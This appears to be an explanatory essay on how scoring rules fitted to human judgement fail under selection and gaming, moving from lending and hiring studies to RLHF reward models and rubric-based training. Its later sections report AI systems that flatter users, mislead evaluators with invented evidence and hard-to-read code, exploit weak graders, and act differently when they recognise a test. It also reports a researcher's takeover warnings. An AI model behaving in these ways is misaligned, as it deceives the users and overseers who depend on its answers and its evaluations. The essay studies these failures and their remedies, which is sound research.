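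The fall in the power-law case also stops at the pool's average, so even the strictest selection is no worse than choosing at random. Harm can grow without limit only if the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal value is worse. As selection gets stricter, the selected cases get worse without limit. Lending might come close to this if the borrowers who never mean to repay are also the most willing to fake a spectacular record.

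If a model of an expert adds up nine-point ratings, its score has a maximum, so no error can raise a candidate's score above it. Scores that add up raw counts or ratios have no such limit, and the financial ratios that Libby gave his loan officers were highly skewed. Capping or rescaling such cues before adding them is a simple precaution.

### Cases that the expert never judged

When a fitted rule is used to search many new cases, the one it picks will probably score higher than any the expert judged. If an expert has judged *n* cases and a new one comes from the same population, the chance that the rule scores it higher than all of them is 1 in *n* + 1. Hughes's experts rated 500 ears of corn. If a farmer had used a formula fitted to those ratings to search 50,000 similar ears, about 100 would have scored higher than any ear in the study, and the farmer would have chosen a show ear from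 among them.

The formula for the five invented ears is unreliable even as a description of the judge when an ear is longer than 10 inches, the longest in the set. It gives 4 points per inch of length, so it would score a 14-inch ear with kernels 7 millimetres wide at 94, far above the judge's highest mark of 79. The judge never saw such an ear and might well have marked it down as a freak, since 10 inches was the textbook ideal.

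Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two reasons a formula fitted to ordinary cases can fail on extreme ones. The formula may be too simple, as when it treats a relationship as a straight line because it is nearly straight in ordinary cases, though it bends further out. Or the world may work differently beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. More data on ordinary cases would help a little with the first problem but not with the second.

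A curved relationship between score and goal shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the goal is *x* − 0.2*x*², where *x* is the standardised score. Among ordinary candidates the score and the goal correlate at 0.96, so few analysts would look for a problem. But the goal peaks at a score of 2.5, and a candidate with a score of 5 is no better than one with a score of zero. On average, the top scorer among 100 candidates has a goal value of 1.21, while the top scorer among 1,000 has 1.12.

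That decline is small because very high scores are rare. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one candidate in 3.5 million reaches 5. An organisation that picks from existing applicants will therefore seldom see a score far beyond the peak. The danger is greater when someone can create new cases designed to score highly, as developers do when they train an AI system to score well on a model of human ratings.

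### Acting on the cues

Using the rule to select candidates doesn't change them, but a different problem arises when the organisation treats the weights as advice on how to improve people. Suppose a firm's managers have always rated people with a certain evening-class certificate highly, and with good reason, because those who gave up their evenings for it were keen. A model fitted to the managers' ratings will give the certificate a positive weight. If the firm then sends everyone on the course, all the scores go up, but nobody becomes keener, and the certificate no longer distinguishes keen people from the rest.

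Acting on a cue helps if the cue causes the goal. For example, a student who studies for an exam may learn the subject. Regression weights cannot identify which cues are causes, and in a model of an expert they reflect only what the expert responded to. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains pupils in test-taking skills, which had been one reason the same pupils did well on two different tests. The scores may go up, but scores on the two tests will correlate less closely than before.

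A rule can also change the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose suggestions gradually shift what a user likes. The designers' measure of satisfaction was right except that it underestimated how easily the user became addicted. Across a wide range of algorithms, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. But out of 100,000 algorithms, the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best scored 56,539. The user and the numbers are invented, but the source of the error is realistic, because a test on past data cannot include changes that the algorithm will cause once it is in use.

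### When candidates know the weights

Strategic classification is computer scientists' name for the study of rules that people try to game. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) traces it to work that includes a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. Hardt's group showed that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but gave an efficient method for certain kinds of manipulation cost.

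A simple version has one cue with weight β. Changing the cue by *d* raises a person's score by β*d* and takes effort equivalent to ½*cd*² points, where *c* measures how hard the cue is to change. Further change is worthwhile until *cd* equals β, so the person moves the cue by β/*c* and gains β²/*c* points. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the points people gain by gaming the cue.

If *c* is the same for everyone, all scores rise by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. The organisation chooses the same candidates, but people have wasted some effort. If *c* varies, the ranking becomes less accurate because it partly measures who is good at gaming. It can improve, however, if the most deserving people find the cue easiest to change.

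Björkegren and colleagues tested these ideas on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya decide on small loans by applying an algorithm to data from the applicant's phone, and borrowers have learned to exploit this. According to a Bloomberg report that the study cites, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them.

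For some weeks the app offered payments for single behaviours, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people they called during working hours. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

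Participants were then offered up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if the app classified them as, for instance, high earners. The standard rules came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak cues. The strategy-robust rules used the same data but allowed for how people would respond. To predict income, the standard rule added points for outgoing calls and texts received, and subtracted points for texts sent. The robust rule gave much less weight to texts sent, ignored texts received, and used evening texts instead, which were harder to manipulate. Some participants saw the exact weights, while others knew only what the app was predicting.

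| Typical error in payments, all predictions pooled | Weights secret | Weights disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rule 23 per cent less accurate. An organisation that switched to the robust rule when it disclosed the weights would have lost only 9.3 per cent compared with using the standard rule and keeping its weights secret. For the income prediction alone, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure was $0.19 and could have been due to chance.

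Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that people respond to weights and that a rule can allow for their response. But the income rule had little accuracy to protect. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as the secret income rule. The rules also predicted measured traits rather than experts' opinions. Publishing the weights from a model of a recruiter would create the same incentive, but the robust method would then protect the rule's fit to the recruiter's opinions, including the mistaken ones.

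### Cover letters after ChatGPT

People can also game a cue without knowing its weight if a new tool makes the cue easy enough to produce. Employers have long read a tailored cover letter as a sign of a good applicant. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, such a sign works because good applicants can produce it with less effort than poor ones. Language models remove most of that effort for everyone.

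Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Workers on the site bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. A language model scored each proposal in the study on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had understood the task.

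Before ChatGPT, on a platform where workers bid for jobs, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Bids ranged from $30 to $250. Better proposals reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job, so employers had good reason to value them. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for a good proposal fell sharply, and proposals no longer predicted whether the people hired would complete the work. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better ones had taken less effort.

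Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Nobody has observed a shift of that size, and the figures depend on their model of the market, in which workers' visible records explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

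Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the platform's AI tool, which arrived in April 2023 and was available only to workers on certain membership plans. Using it raised the tailoring of a letter by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers whose earlier letters had been the most generic gained the most from access. The correlation between tailoring and a callback from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which letters had used it. Reputation scores, which summarise a worker's past jobs and reviews, became 22 per cent more strongly related to callbacks. This probably hurts newcomers, who have no reputation yet.

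Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, though they followed the market for only about five months after the launch. Their result is compatible with the simulation, in which total hires also barely changed and the main difference was who got the work.

Within the first month, employers' callbacks became less closely tied to tailoring, and the change was larger among experienced employers. A formula fitted to the same employers' decisions in early 2023 would have kept giving tailored letters their old weight. It would soon have been out of date for these jobs, but an analyst who tested it only on the older decisions would not have noticed.

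Application letters do not always lose their value as a signal when AI makes them easier to write. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' letters without getting them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using the tools, they valued good human-written letters more. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode about a forthcoming paper of the same name, Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make differences in applicants' skill either harder or easier to see. The outcome depends largely on whether the tools help strong applicants more than weak ones, much as the effect of gaming depends on who finds it easiest. On Freelancer.com, the weaker writers gained most, but workers who spent longer editing the AI's drafts got more offers, so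 the editing may have preserved some of the old signal.

### Secrecy and refitting

The usual defence is to keep the rule secret, and in Nairobi it worked. When participants did not know the weights, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction for them. But they had only a few weeks and stood to gain small sums, while the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months and stood to gain more. Secrecy is even harder to maintain with a model of an expert, because candidates can learn what the expert likes without seeing the formula, as farmers did by going to corn shows. Secrecy also keeps people from finding out how an organisation judged them, and European data protection law gives them some right to know.

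Organisations often keep their rules secret and refit them regularly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this when people could easily manipulate the best cue. The first rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and 4,198 in use. Refitted to the manipulated data, the rule put almost no weight on that cue, and its error in use was 1,491. People then stopped manipulating the cue, so the next refit restored the old weight and the error rose to 4,215. The rules were still alternating between extremes after 1,000 rounds, while a robust rule had an error of about 7 from the start.

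The researchers chose those numbers to make manipulation matter. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, refitted a rule to the data from all past rounds in a similar simulation. The error fell from 3,961 to about 8 after two refits. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, refitting nearly matched the robust method after about four rounds and then got somewhat worse. Refitting can therefore work, but only after the organisation has made bad decisions to learn from.

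Refitting a model of an expert also works only if the expert has noticed the gaming, as the experienced employers on Freelancer.com apparently did. An expert who has begun to defer to the formula, as Cowgill's recruiters did, would give new judgements that just repeat the old rule.

### Robust weights, more measures and weaker selection

Robust weights avoid the cycle of refitting, but setting them requires knowing how easily people can change each cue. Measuring this through weeks of experiments is expensive. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond, but the guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing the cues. Dropping every cue that looks easy to fake is cheaper, but it loses information, since even a manipulable cue can be somewhat informative. The robust method is also slightly less accurate if nobody games the rule.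 In weeks without incentives, its error would have been $3.74, against $3.66 for the standard rule.

Another defence is to use several measures. If five measures each correlate at 0.31 with the goal and their errors are independent, their average correlates at 0.59. The top scorer of 100 would then have an expected goal value of 1.48 instead of 0.78. Gaming five measures at once is also harder than gaming one.

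The calculation assumes independent errors, which models of experts rarely have. Goldberg's 29 clinicians all read the same test scores, and modelling their pooled ratings raised validity only from 0.31 to 0.33. Adding a work sample or a trial period would help more than adding a thirtieth clinician. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also warn that an average has as thick a tail as its thickest-tailed component, so one extreme error can still decide the result. A median is safer because a single error cannot move it far.

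They also suggest choosing at random which measure to apply, so that people cannot prepare for only one. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, this kind of uncertainty reduces gaming only if people dislike risk. Someone who cares only about the average payoff will game each measure in proportion to its chance of being used.

The remaining option is to select less strictly, for instance by drawing at random from the top tenth of scorers. With bell-curve errors and a correlation of 0.31, a candidate drawn this way has an expected goal value of about 0.54, compared with 0.78 for the top scorer of 100. The organisation gives up 0.24 standard deviations to protect itself in case the errors do not follow a bell curve. In the example with clerical slips, which has 1,000 candidates, the random draw does better, with an expected value of 1.74 compared with 1.37 for the top scorer.

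Calculating the right degree of strictness requires knowing the tail of the error distribution, and measuring errors requires some record of the goal. An organisation can at least check its top scorers individually before it acts. This makes it easy to spot a clerical slip of ten standard deviations or a 14-inch ear of corn. But to spot an applicant who has a fluent cover letter and cannot do the job, the employer needs a cue that is harder to fake, such as a short paid trial.

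## AI systems trained on models of human judgement

When there is no answer key, as when a chatbot explains a diagnosis, AI systems are often trained on scores from a model of human judgement. Unlike an employer, who can choose only among the people who apply, a system in training keeps writing new answers, and the kinds that score highest become more common. Errors in the model can therefore shape what the system later writes.

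### From comparisons to a reward model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have a language model write two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called a rater, marks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, the developers fit a reward model to them. This is usually a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the standard formula that connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

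P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88 per cent of the time. Fitting adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them.

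The logistic model that Cousins and colleagues fitted to people's kidney choices uses the same formula, with a weighted sum of the patients' features as *r*. A reward model takes the whole text as input instead of a list of features, so it can respond to combinations and exceptions that a weighted sum of a few cues would miss. But nobody can inspect its weights as an analyst could inspect the corn judge's, so it may score long texts too highly without anyone noticing.

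In other ways it is an ordinary model of the expert, fitted to opinions, and it keeps any mistake that the raters share.

The last step is training against the reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure: the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Developers often also limit how far the system can move from its starting point, by maximising

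average reward − distance / *s*

The distance, known as the KL divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the trained system's answers, measured in nats. The number *s* sets how strongly training favours answers with a higher *r*. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*s* × *r*), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

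### How far developers can push

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when answers are optimized too far for a reward model's scores. Paying people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then selected answers, or trained a language model, for high proxy scores and recorded how the gold score changed.

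The simpler of their two methods is best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. It moves the system a distance of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score had kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the distance, these curves fit the gold score:

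best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value, where the answers are no better than the original model's. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the *d* of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

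Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A larger language model wrote better answers at the start, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising distance had much the same effect as stopping early. Bell-curve errors alone would only have slowed the rise in the gold score, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the comparison data. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

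In a post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation it could typically train to a distance of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. That figure comes from GPT-3-era models and does not indicate a safe limit for today's models. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once AI systems could actively manipulate the reward model.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation occurs with these methods too, and that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits well here. Correcting for length did not prevent it. The problem remains because the system still learns from a limited set of comparisons.

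Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same training into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* ln *k* to the final gold score. But their experiment tests only the link between judgements and the fitted model, since the gold scores were correct by definition. Human raters can misjudge which answer is better, and new comparisons from the same raters would repeat that error.

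### When raters lean towards agreement

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. Suppose a language model is equally likely to accept a user's false belief or to correct it, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time. The fitted rewards for the two answers then differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power *s*.

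| Raters prefer the agreeing answer | Agreement after training, *s* = 1 | *s* = 5 | *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 55% of the time | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 88% | 98% |

Strong training turns raters' mild preference into a nearly fixed rule, much as the model that copied Cowgill's biased recruiter always chose the type of candidate the recruiter usually chose. If raters tend to prefer answers that correct mistakes, the same training makes the system more truthful.

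Shapira and colleagues looked for this pattern in publicly available reward models. They took prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Best-of-*n* selection then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The researchers designed the prompts to elicit agreement, so the percentage does not apply to ordinary conversations.

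They also derive a remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for any answer that endorses a false belief. In the 60 per cent example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at its original 50 per cent. Someone must first decide whether agreement is a mistake here or what people want, because the raters' choices alone cannot show which it is. The penalty also requires software that detects agreement reliably, and training could exploit the detector's errors as well.

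In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. The company believes that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

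OpenAI's tests before the release had generally looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results more. The user trial was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar split in an experiment. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but the answers contained more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague qualifiers and true but misleading statements.

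Raters may not have a settled preference for the reward model to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so averaging would not cancel it. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This shows that a developer's choice of raters can change what the reward model learns about harm, though the remaining raters were not necessarily right.

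### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

Agreement is fairly easy to spot, but RLHF may also make wrong answers harder to recognise, which would be worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with questions about long stories and with programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

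| Task | Rise in evaluators' approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. On the stories, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, training had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. The trained model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator devised.

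Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that faults in the set-up caused much of this. The training software cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

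Fluri and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they made the same cuts to the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories made a large difference. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the other two set-ups.

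*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's group. They stand by their claim, saying that such cuts are common in practice and that hiding the story imitates real raters, who have no time to check a long text. The comparison is reasonable, but unlike this reward model, a rater in a hurry can still look something up.

The two experiments suggest that training favours persuasion over accuracy when neither the system nor its judge has the information needed to answer correctly. Wen's figures are a poor estimate of how often this happens in ordinary training. But the critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

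### Rubrics as weighted sums

Developers can make the standard of judgement explicit with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights that are added up to score an answer. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. Developers at first used such rubrics mostly to test models. Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was among the works that used them for training, in fields such as medicine and science where no simple test can show that an answer is good.

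*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual scoring formula, in which desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. An answer earns the weight of each desirable feature it has, plus the absolute value of the weight of each undesirable feature it avoids. The score is this total divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

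Suppose a parent asks how to treat a toddler's fever, and a rubric gives the answer 5 points for explaining when to seek urgent care, 3 for a correct dose of a suitable medicine and 2 for mentioning fluids. It subtracts 5 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. The absolute values of the weights add up to 15.

| Answer | Urgent care (5) | Correct dose (3) | Fluids (2) | Aspirin (−5) | Score |
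|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | 13/15 = 0.87 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| C, an apology and nothing else | no | no | no | no | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| D, which also recommends an ice bath | yes | yes | yes | no | 15/15 = 1.00 |

Answer D recommends ice baths, which doctors advise against for feverish children, but it gets full marks because the rubric does not mention them. Answer B loses only a third of the marks for its dangerous advice to give aspirin. Failing any answer that recommends aspirin would correct B's score but not D's.

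A rubric resembles a linear model of an expert, except that its author states the weights instead of an analyst inferring them from past judgements. Experts can therefore criticise the weights directly, as people in Denver could criticise the weights for the police bullet. The criteria also vary from question to question, so a rubric can include details that no single formula could cover.

In training, a second language model usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion in the rubric, a role like that of the doctors who coded biopsies for Einhorn. A rubric can therefore fail because the grader misreads an answer or because the criteria leave something out.

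### High scores for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two kinds of failure. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics that software generated from reference answers. They trained one version with a weak grader, which agreed with a panel of three leading AI models on about 76 to 83 per cent of the criteria, and another with a strong grader, which agreed on 92 per cent.

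With the weak grader, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, among the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. The most common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part. With the strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Larger language models exploited the weak grader at nearly the same rate, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a model's size made little difference to over-optimisation.

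Training with a strong grader did not improve the qualities that the rubrics left out. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it compared them by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

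The criteria suggest why, since about 90 per cent of the rubrics' total weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9 per cent went to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be false, padded or irrelevant. In HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, the split was less lopsided, at 76 to 22.5 per cent.

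Mahmoud and colleagues did not rebalance the weights to see whether the answers improved, so this explanation rests on a correlation. Their judges of overall quality were AI models, which may miss the same problems. However, the researchers used the same panel with and without the rubric, so a general bias against the trained model cannot explain the reversal.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern in medical consultations. Training on a summed rubric raised coverage of the required content by 5 points but cut appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. A different training method with the same reward did equally badly, which suggests that the reward was the cause. AI judges from two model families compared the answers without seeing the rubric. Those from one family preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of comparisons, and those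 from the other preferred it in nearly all.

### Repairing the rubric

One remedy is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this that needs no outside judge. They show the language model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely those answers would have been without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking midway through training, at about the point where the panel's score peaked, although the training score was still rising. The signal can show that the model has stopped learning to meet the rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete.

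*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. This resembles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's suggestion of choosing measures at random to make gaming harder. Dropping criteria may discourage tricks that depend on particular ones, but it cannot penalise something that none of the criteria mention, such as an ice bath.

*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins. This comes closer to solving the problem of missing criteria, provided that the repair process can find the faults in advance. Some faults appear only once the model has begun to exploit them, so developers would still need to read high-scoring answers during training and add criteria to address the faults they find.

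### Outcomes, scores and stated values

In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid much of this by rewarding results that a computer can check. Mahmoud and colleagues describe such rewards as highly effective in those fields. The models that Wen's group trained on true correctness were right more often and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Better grading also helps in other fields. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the strong grader cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

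Checkable outcomes and better rubrics narrow the gap between score and purpose, but how far depends on how much of the purpose the check covers. Wen's programming reward was also checkable, but it relied on two simple tests, and many programs could pass both without working.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is much more worried. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), which covers the Hinton Lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026, reports his concern that training rewards AI systems for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. If so, good behaviour in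 a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects that fixing exploits and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". The experiments on raters and rubrics support his premise that systems learn to exploit scores. They are much weaker evidence for a takeover, which also depends on what future systems will be able to do and whether people can stop them.

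In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A rubric also gives too little guidance in situations its author did not foresee.

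OpenAI's updated Model Spec only partly replaces rules with values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style but kept firm safety boundaries and an order of priority for conflicting instructions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

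Stating a value also does not train a model to follow it. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and is exploring new training methods. If those methods score answers, a person or a grading model will have to decide whether an answer shows care, and training could reward caring phrases instead of useful help.

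Examples can make a value more definite, but Mowshowitz objects that in many of the new ones, several considerations already support the answer. These examples give little guidance for hard cases, where an honest answer might be harsher than a caring one. Only examples of such conflicts can show a model how much weight OpenAI wants each value to have.
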